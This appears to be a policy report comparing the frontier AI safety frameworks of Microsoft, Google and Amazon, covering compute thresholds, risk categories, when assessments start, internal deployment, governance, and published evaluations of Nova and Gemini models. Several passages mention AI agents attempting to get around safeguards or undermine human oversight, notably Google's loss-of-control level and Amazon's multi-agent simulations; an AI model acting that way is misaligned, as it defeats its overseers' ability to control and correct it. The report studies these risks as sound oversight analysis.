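Suppose a Microsoft team uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to fine-tune another company's model. If the supplier has disclosed that the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. The team has used only half of that, so the rule doesn't require a screening. If the supplier hasn't disclosed its figure, the limit drops to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the team has exceeded, so Microsoft has to screen the model. The finished models could be identical in both cases, but the supplier's disclosure removes the need for a screening unless one of the named laws requires it.

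The default can also be more lenient than the ordinary rule. If Microsoft knows that the original training took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10²⁴, and a fine-tune of 3 × 10²⁴ is covered. If Microsoft doesn't know, the default limit of 3.3 × 10²⁴ applies, and the same fine-tune is not covered. The default is stricter only when the base model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Microsoft applies the default only to frontier models, many of which probably exceed that figure.

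A fixed fraction produces odd results for very large and very small models. A team could add almost 10²⁶ FLOP to a base model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ without reaching the limit, even though that addition is about ten times the EU's figure for an entire model. Read literally, the rule would also require screening for a tiny model whose developers had increased its training compute by half. Microsoft presumably doesn't intend this, since it writes that it doesn't want to burden less capable models with the framework.

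The one-third rule matters most for models that Microsoft obtains elsewhere, because Microsoft repeats the screening of its own in-scope frontier models at least every six months, partly to measure what fine-tuning and new tools have added. The rule measures effort, so a brief fine-tune on unusually dangerous data would not trigger it.

### The risks each company tracks

All three companies track weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR found in December 2025 that these were the most common subjects in twelve developers' policies, though many policies covered only biological weapons or only some of the others. Amazon tracks only those three subjects, while Microsoft and Google also track manipulation and the loss of human control.

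| Risk | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Four-step scale | One critical level and one lower, "tracked" level | One threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Four-step scale | One critical level | One threshold |
| Autonomy and AI research | Four-step scale | Two critical levels | One threshold |
| Loss of human control | Listed, no threshold yet | One tracked level | Not listed |
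| Harmful manipulation | Listed, no threshold yet | One critical level, marked exploratory | Not listed |

Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for manipulation and loss of control before release, and how much of either risk to accept. Until it decides, evaluators have no published description for rating a highly manipulative model. Google introduced its manipulation level in September 2025. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result.

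In April 2026, Google added tracked levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe. The tracked level for loss of control concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it can learn enough about its own circumstances, and get around basic oversight well enough, that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The GovAI researcher welcomes the earlier warning but calls the definition "notably vague" because Google doesn't name the tests it would use. The researcher also complains that Google doesn't explain how it distinguishes significant from severe harm from weapons.

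The companies set very different thresholds for AI research. A model reaches Amazon's only if it replaces human researchers and fully automates the development of dangerous frontier models. It reaches Google's lower level if people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. A model that doubled the pace of a laboratory's work without replacing anyone would probably reach Google's lower level but would clearly not reach Amazon's threshold. Microsoft would rate that model as high if it could complete several days' worth of general work on its own, correcting complex errors as it went, or do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert.

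### Three thresholds for cyberattacks

All three companies have a finished threshold for cyberattacks, so readers can compare their wording closely. For Microsoft, the table uses the "high" rating, the lowest that triggers extra review.

| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | An attacker of low to medium skill | Unspecified | A moderately skilled attacker, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge of the field |
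| What the attacker can then do | Create and carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Carry out high-impact attacks | Discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| How much help is enough | "Meaningful" uplift | Enough for additional expected harm "at severe scale" | "Material" uplift |
| Point of comparison | Existing tools and information, including open-weight models | A world without generative AI | Other publicly available research and tools |

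Suppose a model can write and run ransomware for a criminal with little training. The ransomware uses only flaws that software makers have already fixed, and its victims are hospitals that haven't installed the updates. The model doesn't meet Amazon's threshold, because it hasn't discovered any new vulnerabilities. Microsoft would probably rate it as high, since complex malware against hospitals is close to one of Microsoft's examples.

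Google's answer depends on expected harm, which is the chance of a successful attack multiplied by the damage, added up over all the attackers. Suppose 200 gangs each attempt one major attack a year, the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%, and each success costs $500 million. The additional expected harm is:

200 × (0.03 − 0.01) × $500 million = $2 billion a year

Google doesn't publish a figure for "severe", so even someone who accepted all these estimates couldn't tell whether the model had reached the level. Expected harm is still a sensible measure because it accounts for the number of attackers and how well their victims can defend themselves, but it is much harder to test in a laboratory than the ability to find a new flaw.

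Suppose a different model lets a computer science graduate find unknown flaws in engineering software and automatically steal designs through them. This closely fits Amazon's description but fits Microsoft's less well, because quiet theft is neither highly disruptive nor destructive. Microsoft's "medium" rating doesn't fit either, since it covers help with phishing and with planning an attack "but not execution". An evaluator would have to choose between a description that is too mild and one that is too severe. Whether the model fits Google's description would again depend on the total damage.

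Of the three companies, only Microsoft has a still higher cyber rating, called critical. A model is critical if it gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in identifying and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or if it enables well-resourced experts to defeat hardened targets with novel methods. Google and Amazon treat a model as crossing the same threshold whether it does so narrowly or by a wide margin, though both can choose stronger safeguards in the second case.

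The points of comparison in the table's last row could matter more over time than the descriptions of the attacker. If someone releases a powerful open-weight model, which anyone can download, Microsoft's evaluators may find that their own model adds little to what attackers already have, and could rate it lower than they would have a month earlier. Google's baseline excludes generative AI, so competitors' releases don't affect whether a model reaches the level. But they can affect whether Google accepts the residual risk, which it may do if similarly capable public models have weaker safeguards. Amazon's phrase "existing tools" could include other companies' AI models, but Amazon's only example is internet search.

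There is a reasonable argument for considering what is already available, since withholding one model does little good if criminals can download an equivalent. But if each developer cites the others' models, safeguards could weaken across the industry without any company deciding to weaken them. Under Google's fixed baseline, evaluators must at least record that a model has reached the level before anyone considers what else is available.

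### What starts an assessment

Microsoft screens a model during pre-training (the long first stage of learning from text), after pre-training, after the later training that refines the model, and before deployment. The early tests leave time to pause if a model is improving unusually fast. If the screening shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft does a deeper assessment, which it repeats if the risk changes materially after release, for example because customers can now fine-tune the model.

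In the deeper assessment, evaluators try to draw out everything the model can do. They may fine-tune it for the dangerous task, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. Microsoft wants evaluators to match the resources of the attackers they have in mind, because only asking the model plain questions could miss an ability that a determined group would quickly find.

Google carries out a full "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. The previous edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, had the same trigger. A later version of the model needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. For example, Google could release a new Gemini version that is much better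 at mathematics without a full assessment if the previous version was far from every threshold.

Versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. Google checks them for changes in ability after further training, using details such as size and benchmark scores, and it may add a lighter set of tests for dangerous abilities. It also sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below its critical levels, to catch a model that could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, Google may move the threshold.

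Google may skip the full assessment for small private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the residual risk even on the assumption that the model has reached a critical level. This exception is useful because outside experts often need access to a model before anyone can assess it properly.

Amazon evaluates frontier models during training and before deployment, and re-evaluates deployed models before major updates that could "meaningfully" enhance their abilities. Amazon uses "materially" instead in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD, and defines neither word. Evaluators first test the upper limit of what the model can do, then test whether the safeguards are adequate once developers have added them. Amazon doesn't say how often it tests during training or whether a fixed event, such as reaching a certain amount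 of compute, triggers the first test.

On paper, Microsoft has the most definite schedule. Google's triggers are precise but depend heavily on release, and Amazon commits to the right stages but gives few dates or conditions.

### Release outside the company and use inside it

A model can be useful to a company, and dangerous, long before any customer sees it. Google has the most detailed rules on this. It distinguishes three kinds of deployment:

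- External deployment is release to "entities outside of Google".
- Internal deployment is release restricted to Google employees for internal use.
- High-risk internal deployment is employee use that could enable a severe threat, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research.

Google requires deployment mitigations for misuse risks (weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation) only when it releases a model externally. If a new Gemini model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, Google has to add safeguards such as refusal training and monitoring, and show that the residual risk is acceptable, before selling it. The framework doesn't require those safeguards before Google's own engineers use the model to look for bugs. Google still has to protect the weights adequately, because a thief could strip out the safeguards. Google argues that background checks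 and access restrictions deal well enough with the risk of employees misusing the model.

That argument is plausible for the security team, who need a model that will discuss attacks. It is weaker if tens of thousands of employees have access, since Google's recommended security level for these models includes measures against insiders. But those measures mainly protect the weights, and an employee with ordinary access can use the model without stealing them.

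The rules for AI research and loss of control go further. If a model reaches one of those levels, Google requires an acceptable residual risk before high-risk internal deployment as well as before external release. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced the previous edition, explained that a model that speeds up AI research will probably become part of the development process, where it could do harm by acting in ways nobody directed. It referred to "large-scale" internal deployments, whereas the current definition of high-risk deployment depends on what employees use the model for. It would cover a small team that lets a model redesign Google's security systems, but not a large team that uses it to draft emails.

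Google does the full assessment before external release, so it is unclear how it would know in time that a model used only by its staff had reached one of these levels. It also assesses models at various points in development and can use data on how much its own research has accelerated. For the lower research level, it may have to rely on that data, because a model reaches that level only after people have used it to accelerate AI progress. The safeguards would then start after some of the use they are meant to control.

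Google doesn't define "Google" in its glossary, so it's unclear whether the term includes other Alphabet companies. If Google DeepMind let engineers at Waymo, an Alphabet company outside Google, use an unreleased Gemini model to write software, the release would be external on a literal reading, because Waymo's staff aren't Google employees. Google would have to assess the model before giving them access and, if the model had reached a misuse threshold, add the safeguards it requires for customers.

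The most natural reading of "restricted to Google employees" seems to be the literal one, which makes affiliates such as Waymo external. It is also the safest, since Google can't assume that an affiliate has the same access controls. Google might instead treat affiliates as insiders because they share a parent, although that is hard to reconcile with the wording. It could also accept that Waymo is external but use the exception for small private releases and delay the full assessment. The text doesn't mention Alphabet's other companies, and contractors who work in Google's offices without being its employees raise the same problem.

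Microsoft doesn't define deployment by who receives the model, or say whether a trial among its own programmers would count. If a model rates as high or critical, Microsoft requires further review and mitigations "prior to deployment", which could include release to its own departments. It also limits access to the weights of its most capable models, mainly to core researchers and the safety and security teams, but most of its other examples of safeguards concern customers and users. Its evaluators screen frontier models from pre-training onwards, so the tests should start before staff have much chance to use them. If Microsoft can't reduce a risk sufficiently, it promises to pause development as well as deployment, so whether internal use counts as deployment would matter less.

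Amazon does not promise to halt development. In its December 2025 comparison of twelve policies, METR found that eight, including Microsoft's and Google DeepMind's, set conditions for halting development. It listed Amazon only among the companies with conditions for halting deployment.

Amazon's central rule is that a model at or above a threshold "will not be publicly deployed" without appropriate mitigations. Elsewhere in the document, Amazon writes that it "will not deploy" such a model until safeguards are in place. An employee could read the second sentence as barring internal use too, but the first makes that reading less likely. So does the description of safety measures, several of which filter what customers ask and what the model answers.

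Some protections would still apply inside Amazon. The company tests models during training, promises security measures for any model that reaches a threshold, and requires engineers to belong to the right permission group to operate a model. These controls determine who can use a model but set few limits on what those people may do with it. This omission is serious for Amazon's AI research threshold, because a model that could replace researchers would be most valuable to Amazon's own laboratory. The company could use it to design the next generation of Nova models without releasing it, so the bar on public deployment would not apply.

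## How the two sets of rules fit together on paper

Each frontier framework includes a few short sentences that connect it to the company's group-wide rules. None of the three frameworks states which set of rules prevails, so staff in a dispute would have to infer a lot from those sentences.

### The linking clauses

Microsoft links the two sets of rules in the tables that define its risk ratings. Beside the low and medium ratings, it writes that deployment is allowed "in line with Responsible AI Program requirements." A model rated low for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy must therefore still go through the group-wide programme before release, and reviewers there may find that it treats people unfairly or leaks personal data.

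For models rated high or critical, Microsoft asks for further review and mitigations but doesn't mention the programme. These models aren't exempt, because the programme covers frontier models too. Microsoft's safeguards also have to bring a high-rated model down to low or medium before release, and the condition for those ratings would presumably then apply.

Google describes its framework as a complement to its other responsibility and safety practices, which also cover less severe risks. In the part on mitigations, Google writes that other considerations may lead to "more stringent mitigations" than the framework specifies, because the framework deals only with significant and severe risks from powerful capabilities. Under this wording, the framework's safeguards are a minimum. A privacy or child-safety reviewer can add to them but not remove them.

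This works only if everyone agrees on which rule is stricter. A rule to keep users' conversations for longer is stricter about misuse but laxer about privacy. If the safety team wants long retention and the privacy team wants short retention, each can call its own demand stricter, and Google's sentence doesn't help to choose between them.

Google DeepMind writes on its frontier safety web page that it uses the framework alongside the AI Principles, which "guide our overall safety practices in AI". This suggests the Principles rank higher, but they are too broad to settle a dispute about retention periods. Google also mentions "escalation procedures", so someone presumably decides such disputes, but it doesn't publish the criteria. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin.

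Amazon's wording links the two sets of rules most closely, saying that its framework "will be incorporated into the Amazon-wide Responsible AI Governance Program". On its own, this would make the frontier framework one part of the group-wide rules. But Amazon gives a narrower purpose, which is company-wide "visibility" into what the framework requires and whether teams follow it. A central team could see that a model had missed a requirement without having the power to act. Amazon also wrote the sentence in the future tense, in February 2025, and set no date for the change.

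Amazon's two sets of rules also share safeguards. The frontier framework's list of mitigations includes training for the eight responsible AI dimensions and filters that check answers against the company's responsible AI objectives. Because one filter can serve both sets of rules, an engineer who loosens it after customers complain about needless refusals could also weaken the protection against weapons misuse.

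The frontier frameworks have no clause setting out which rules take precedence. The group-wide rules might have one, but Microsoft's 2026 Standard and Amazon's builder requirements aren't public. The closest thing to a ranking is in Microsoft's paragraph on monitoring, which commits the company to measures that achieve its safety and security goals "in compliance with existing law and contractual agreements". Laws and contracts thus come before any particular safeguard. The sentence doesn't mention internal policies, so a safeguard might override a privacy policy that isn't part of a law or contract.

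### When two rules can contradict each other

The missing clause matters less because many of the rules are prohibitions, and two prohibitions can't contradict each other. The company must avoid any release that either rule forbids, and it can always do so by holding the model back.

Suppose a company proposes 100 releases in a year. Of these, 4 fail the frontier tests, 15 fail the group-wide reviews, and 2 fail both. The company stops 4 + 15 − 2 = 17 releases and goes ahead with 83. Nobody has to decide which set of rules ranks higher, and the order of the reviews doesn't affect the result. However, a mistaken refusal by either group of reviewers is enough to stop a sound product.

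Two rules can contradict each other when one requires what the other forbids. For example, a safeguard may require a service to keep users' conversations while a privacy rule requires it to delete them. Before launch, the company could still obey both by never offering the service, since there would be no conversations to keep or delete. Together, the rules therefore amount to a ban on release that neither contains alone. Probably nobody intended that ban, and commercial pressure will usually force someone to choose between the rules.

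Once a model is in service, leaving it unchanged can do harm. Suppose a chatbot starts to reveal customers' personal details, and the privacy team demands a corrected model the same day. The corrected model is also much better at programming, so the frontier framework requires two weeks of tests. The company can obey both rules only by switching the chatbot off during the tests, which may be unacceptable if a hospital relies on it.

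A contradiction can also arise when people treat one approval as sufficient. Refusing a model on grounds of fairness is consistent with its having passed the severe-risk tests, but not with a rule that any model passing them may go on sale. Google writes that a model below every capability threshold poses "an acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment". In context this concerns only significant and severe risks, but a manager could quote it alone as permission to launch. Microsoft leaves less room for this mistake because it puts the permission and its limit in the same sentence.

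Four invented cases show how often such contradictions would occur.

### Monitoring and privacy

Suppose a company's evaluators conclude that a new model could help someone develop a nerve agent over several months by answering questions that look harmless individually. The evaluators want to store every conversation for six months so that software can search for patterns, but the company's cloud business has promised its customers that it doesn't store any conversations.

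According to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't store or log customers' prompts to the Nova models or the models' responses. On its own Nova website, Amazon retains users' interactions, partly to enforce its terms. Because of these different privacy rules, staff could search the website's records for a pattern spread over several months, but they would have no stored text to search on Bedrock.

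Whether the two demands conflict depends on how rigidly the company defines the safeguard. Each of the three frameworks requires a company to reduce the risk sufficiently, and monitoring is one of several possible methods. None requires it to store every conversation. The company could scan conversations as they happen and keep only the suspicious ones. If the service handles 50 million conversations a month and the software flags one in 10,000, the company would store 5,000 a month. It would still miss an attacker whose questions all look innocent, so it could also limit the model to customers whose identity it has checked, or keep the model off the service that promises no storage.

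The contradiction remains only if none of these measures lowers the risk enough. The company then has to break its promise, accept more risk or withhold the model. If the promise is contractual, Microsoft's clause on laws and contracts would rule out breaking it. Google's and Amazon's frameworks contain no comparable instruction.

### Publishing abilities and hiding hazards

Group-wide rules encourage companies to be open about what a system can do. Suppose evaluators find that a model can correct mistakes in four difficult steps of making a toxin but always fails at a fifth. Under a transparency rule, the company might publish both findings. A security specialist would object that an attacker could learn from the report which steps the model can help with and which need a human chemist.

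The same tension exists within Microsoft's frontier framework. Microsoft promises to publish a model's capabilities, limitations and risk rating, while taking care to minimise "information hazards", meaning facts that are dangerous to spread. It also suggests that the documentation could describe tasks that a model would have to perform to be rated high or critical, but reliably fails. These descriptions would reassure customers but would also show an attacker what help to find elsewhere. Ranking the frontier framework above the group-wide standard wouldn't resolve this tension, because the frontier framework contains both aims.

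Companies can usually reconcile openness with secrecy by giving different readers different amounts of detail. For example, Google aims to share test results and mitigation plans with the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The public might learn only the overall result, which independent researchers can't check from a one-line summary. Openness and secrecy directly conflict only if a rule demands full publication, and the group-wide rules largely let the companies decide how much detail to publish.

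### Refusals and useful answers for biologists

Suppose a company sells laboratories an assistant that helps with experiments on viruses. It receives 10,000 questions a day, 10 of them from people who are planning harm. A filter blocks 90% of the harmful questions and 5% of the legitimate ones:

- harmful questions blocked: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- legitimate questions blocked: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Fewer than 2% of the refusals are justified, so a reviewer applying the group-wide standard could reasonably conclude that the product doesn't serve its intended users. But it could also be reasonable for a reviewer applying the frontier framework to insist on a filter that blocks nine out of ten dangerous questions.

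The company can still satisfy both reviewers. Under Microsoft's 2022 Standard, for example, a team can withdraw an intended use instead of weakening the filter. If the company stops offering the assistant for work on viruses, it obeys both sets of rules, but biologists lose a useful tool.

A less wasteful solution is to refuse less often when the company knows who is asking. Google lists user verification among its possible safeguards, and Microsoft may release advanced models to groups of trusted users first. AWS lets Nova customers with approved business uses, such as cybersecurity work, adjust some safeguards, but it keeps others fixed for everyone, including those that protect children and privacy. Its examples of fixed controls don't include any for weapons, but AWS doesn't say the list is complete.

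Customers with looser filters use a somewhat different system from the one the frontier evaluators tested, so whoever approves the change needs to know what the evaluators assumed. Verification may also be unfair, because a large university can prove its credentials more easily than a small hospital laboratory in a poor country. This gives the group-wide reviewers a reason to examine a safeguard that the frontier team designed.

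### Severe-risk tests and a failed fairness review

Suppose a model rates low for every severe risk, but a fairness review finds that it answers medical questions much less accurately in Bengali than in English. If the model needs approval under both sets of rules, these findings don't conflict, and the company has to improve the model or hold it back.

However, the fairness reviewers may not have the power to stop the release. Microsoft's frontier framework gives bias and discrimination as examples of residual risks that depend on context and local laws. Microsoft describes these risks in the documentation and expects those who build the model into products to do further testing and mitigation. A model could therefore go on sale with a documented weakness. This is sensible for a general model, since nobody can test all of its thousands of uses in advance. But it means that a failed review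 leads only to a warning, and a clinic that buys the model may have neither the data nor the staff to correct the weakness.

Fixing the problem can also mean that severe risks have to be assessed again. If the developers train the model on more medical text in Bengali, it may become better at biology in general, or start to answer dangerous questions in Bengali that it used to refuse. Google would have to check whether the new version's abilities had changed materially. A company that leaves its fairness review until last may therefore have to repeat its frontier tests. The order of the reviews made no difference to the 100 proposed releases, but it can affect the cost and the launch date.

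### Nova Premier under both sets of rules

Amazon's model reports show how the two sets of rules work together in practice. In its April 2025 technical report on Nova Premier, Amazon (2025) presents one group of tests for its responsible AI objectives and another for the frontier framework. For the first group, Amazon used internal tests of safety, privacy, veracity and transparency, and public tests, including one for biased text. It also hired outside firms to look for problems such as hate speech, political misinformation and extremism. The report doesn't include scores for these tests. For the frontier framework, Amazon reports that the model is below the threshold in all three risk areas.

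Several weapons exercises are in the responsible AI group. The Gomes Group looked for weaknesses involving chemical synonyms, and Deloitte tested knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Nemesys Insights, a firm that assesses such risks, explored sabotage and plutonium theft at nuclear facilities. The topic alone therefore doesn't determine which set of rules applies. The frontier verdict depends more narrowly on whether the model would enable a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon.

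*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes the frontier tests more fully. Nemesys gave the model 120 questions about biology, and three experts independently scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the questions, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 78 directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as questions it definitely should not answer. The paper reports this as a 61% failure rate, which implies about 72 such questions in total. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

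Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that is necessary, but not sufficient, for crossing the biological weapons threshold. Krishna and colleagues judged the model safe for public release. The two conclusions are compatible, because accurate answers to separate questions don't give a non-expert a working weapon. But Nemesys's result is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement in the technical report that its responsible AI tests "ensure consistent rejection of unsafe or ambiguous prompts". Amazon may have used easier questions, and Nemesys described its analysis as limited and exploratory. Even so, the model gave 44 answers where experts wanted a refusal, which looks like a failure on the safety dimension regardless of whether the model crossed the frontier threshold.

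Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed on research tasks. Another AI agent invented the scenarios, and AI judges looked for unsafe use of tools, attempts to get around safeguards and disregard for constraints. The judges flagged 32.2% of the Nova Premier agents for review, compared with 17.4% of agents using the older Nova Pro. Amazon found that none of the behaviour crossed a frontier threshold. A reviewer concerned with controllability, one of the eight dimensions, might have seen this near-doubling as a problem in itself. Krishna and colleagues don't discuss it in those terms, and they cite only the frontier framework and Amazon's commitments at the Paris summit in their verdict.

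Amazon's own security staff carried out the human tests for cyberattacks, trying to make malware with the model's help and to find unknown flaws in open-source software. For AI research, METR examined records of six tasks and found that the model's solutions either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solutions. METR also noticed that Amazon's filters had been active during the simulations, and recommended repeating some of the tests without them. Filters also blocked an attack in one of the cyber challenges. The filters make these tests weaker evidence of the model's full ability, which Amazon's framework requires evaluators to measure separately from the safeguards. Nova Premier is now mostly of historical interest, because AWS's *Nova Premier* page gives 14 September 2026 as its end-of-life date.

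### Nova 2.0 Lite and the radiological result

Amazon launched Nova 2.0 Lite on 2 December 2025, according to AWS's *Nova 2 Lite* page. In its technical report on the Nova 2 family, Amazon again separated the responsible AI tests from the frontier tests. The frontier tests covered the Lite, Pro and Omni models, but the report doesn't list the speech model, Sonic. Amazon wrote that it was still assessing weapons risks, but that the results so far were below the threshold.

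The fuller evaluation, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), followed in January. It reports on a study that Nemesys ran with nearly 800 participants. The study found that the model was below the overall weapons threshold but gave participants "meaningful" help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for related topics. The paper doesn't give the size of the effect or the participants' backgrounds. It also doesn't date the finding, so readers can't tell whether the extra safeguards were in place when the model went on sale.

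Amazon's framework didn't require the new filters, because Nova 2.0 Lite hadn't reached a threshold. Krishna and colleagues attribute them to Amazon's "safety-first commitment" and don't name a rule. The safety dimension of the group-wide programme would have been a natural basis, but the team may have fixed the problem without asking which rule applied. Amazon added the filters even though its framework, unlike Google's, has no clause expressly allowing for safeguards beyond its requirements.

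Krishna and colleagues also compare three Nova models on tests of laboratory knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. In ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench, models have to correct mistakes in laboratory procedures. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems, on which expert virologists average 22.1% even with internet access.

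| Test | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Nova 2.0 Lite, a low-cost model, roughly matches Amazon's previous flagship, and both score above the virologists' average. Scores like these don't establish whether a model has reached Amazon's threshold, because answering questions about experiments is much easier than guiding a beginner through a whole weapons project. But they help explain why Amazon also commissioned a large study with human participants.

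In the cyber tests, Nova 2.0 Lite did 7.5% better than Nova 1.0 Pro on 40 challenges, mainly because it solved more of the easy ones. Testers then used it on Hack The Box, a platform of practice networks, first letting it work alone, then adding context where it had failed, and finally working alongside it. They found only a marginal improvement in cloud security testing over people working without it.

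METR again agreed that the model was below the AI research threshold. It relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied, along with information that helped it put an upper limit on how long Amazon could have used the model internally before release. METR had previously given Amazon feedback on the framework. Its judgement is useful outside evidence, but METR did not run independent tests.

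The authors conclude that the model is safe for public release under the frontier framework. They don't report results for fairness or privacy, although they belong to a team called Amazon Nova Responsible AI. Amazon may therefore connect the two sets of rules more closely in how it organises its teams than in the conclusions it publishes. The authors also treat their findings as indicative for Nova Act, an Amazon product for building agents that operate websites and other software, because it uses a custom version of the same model. The results for severe risks may well apply to Nova Act, but the risk that an agent orders the wrong goods or submits the wrong form is a separate matter for the group-wide reviewers.

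### Gemini 3 Pro and Microsoft's models

Google DeepMind divides the material between two documents, both from November 2025. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes the model in general, including its limitations, safeguards and safety performance. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and manipulation. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. This split makes it easier to see which set of rules a verdict belongs to, but readers need both documents to understand the whole decision.

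*Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports second-hand that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached several of the alert thresholds that Gemini 3 Pro had already reached, and no new ones. Reaching an alert threshold doesn't block a release, but Google has to analyse how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response. Mowshowitz also writes that the two models had about the same ordinary safety scores, though the newer one was better at AI research. A model can therefore move closer to a frontier threshold without a visible change in its ordinary safety scores. He complains that Google published only a brief summary of the newer model's frontier tests.

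Microsoft's framework calls for documentation that combines both kinds of result. For each frontier model, this documentation should summarise the evaluations and safeguards, list prohibited uses and identify residual risks such as bias. Microsoft also promises to publish the model's risk classification. The key risks Microsoft lists for MAI-Thinking-1 don't show which set of rules its developers applied. A published rating for each severe risk, from low to critical, would be much clearer evidence that Microsoft had applied the frontier framework in full.

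### One document or two

The best practical argument for a single document is that both sets of rules apply to the same models and often to the same filters. One team could decide how much a model should refuse, how long to store conversations and what to publish, and record its reasons in one place. Companies already report this way to some extent. In its submission to the OECD, Amazon describes its red teaming for fairness, privacy and weapons knowledge together, and refers readers to the frontier framework for more detail.

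The argument against merging the texts is that rare, severe risks could get lost in a manual written mainly for everyday products. Very few of the thousands of products and features that Microsoft's employees submit for review can be frontier models. Even with a single text, staff would still have to decide how much privacy to give up for a given reduction in risk.

A separate frontier document is easier for outsiders to check. A company can publish it without revealing the rest of its internal manual, and specialists can revise it as the tests improve. Google has issued four versions of its framework in less than two years. METR (2025) has released a sample framework that any developer can adapt. It draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and partly on California's law.

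But METR warns that it doesn't consider the sample state of the art or believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could adopt a respectable text and change few of its practices. Separate documents also make it easier for each team to treat a problem as the other team's job. Publishing frontier rules doesn't require a separate document, since a company could publish the frontier chapter of a combined rulebook and revise that chapter independently of the rest.

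The case for a separate document seems stronger, mainly because outsiders can hold a company to it. Its weakness is how it connects to the other rules, but a short clause on which rules take precedence could largely fix that. Under such a clause, a refusal under either set of rules could stop a release, and a named executive could choose between incompatible safeguards while the model stays unreleased. The clause would also need to cover models already in service, because leaving a faulty one running while executives deliberate can also do harm.

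## Who can approve or stop a release

People have to decide which safeguards to use when two rules call for incompatible ones, and whether a model is ready when its test results are open to interpretation. Microsoft and Amazon describe the people who make these decisions by role or rank, while Google's framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

Evaluators test the model, someone recommends a decision, and someone more senior makes it. Evaluators have far more power if a bad result automatically stops a launch than if an executive can overrule their report. Each company's board of directors oversees the managers but seldom decides on individual products.

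### Microsoft's executive officers

At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on whether to release a model. They receive the model's risk ratings from before and after mitigation and a recommendation to deploy it. Microsoft's framework requires the recommendation to show that the model's risk is now low or medium, that its benefits outweigh the residual risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy release.

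The officers must also judge whether the people behind the recommendation tried in good faith to find out what the model can do. Suppose evaluators rate a model medium for cyberattacks after a week of tests in which it lacked programming tools that an attacker could easily supply. The officers could send the recommendation back even though the scores meet the requirement, because nobody tried to measure the model's full ability.

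The officers have the most freedom in weighing benefits against residual risk, since Microsoft doesn't explain how to compare the two.

Microsoft doesn't name the officers. The most likely candidates are Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, who lead its Responsible AI Council. If either is responsible, the decision would be made outside the Microsoft AI division that trains the models. But Microsoft doesn't limit whom the officers can delegate to, so one could apparently pass the decision to a manager inside that division. The framework gives the Office of Responsible AI, which rules on sensitive uses, no role in the decision. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft also took part in a joint safety board with OpenAI.

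It is also unclear who writes the recommendation. The officers approve or reject proposals to deploy, so if nobody proposes deploying a model, it is not deployed and they may never hear about it. A cautious author can therefore informally veto a release by not proposing it. If the author is eager to deploy, the officers get most of their information from someone who wants the release approved. Microsoft limits this influence by requiring evaluators to record their assumptions and any doubts about their methods, and by having experts who are independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside evaluators.

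### Amazon's senior leadership

If an Amazon model exceeds a capability threshold, the team that tested it must report the result to the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon's senior leadership then reviews the plan for mitigations, including how the company will measure whether they work, and must approve the mitigations before deployment. It also reviews the results of the safeguard tests as part of a "go/no-go decision".

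The three recipients have different interests. The senior vice president, presumably Peter DeSantis since the reorganisation of December 2025, is responsible for releasing Nova models to customers. The security chief and the lawyers lose less from a delay and would have to deal with the consequences of a disaster. Amazon doesn't say whether all three must agree, or whether they are the "senior leadership" that makes the decision. If the senior vice president decides after consulting the other two, the person with the strongest reason to launch makes the final decision. The arrangement is much stricter if any of the three can block a release.

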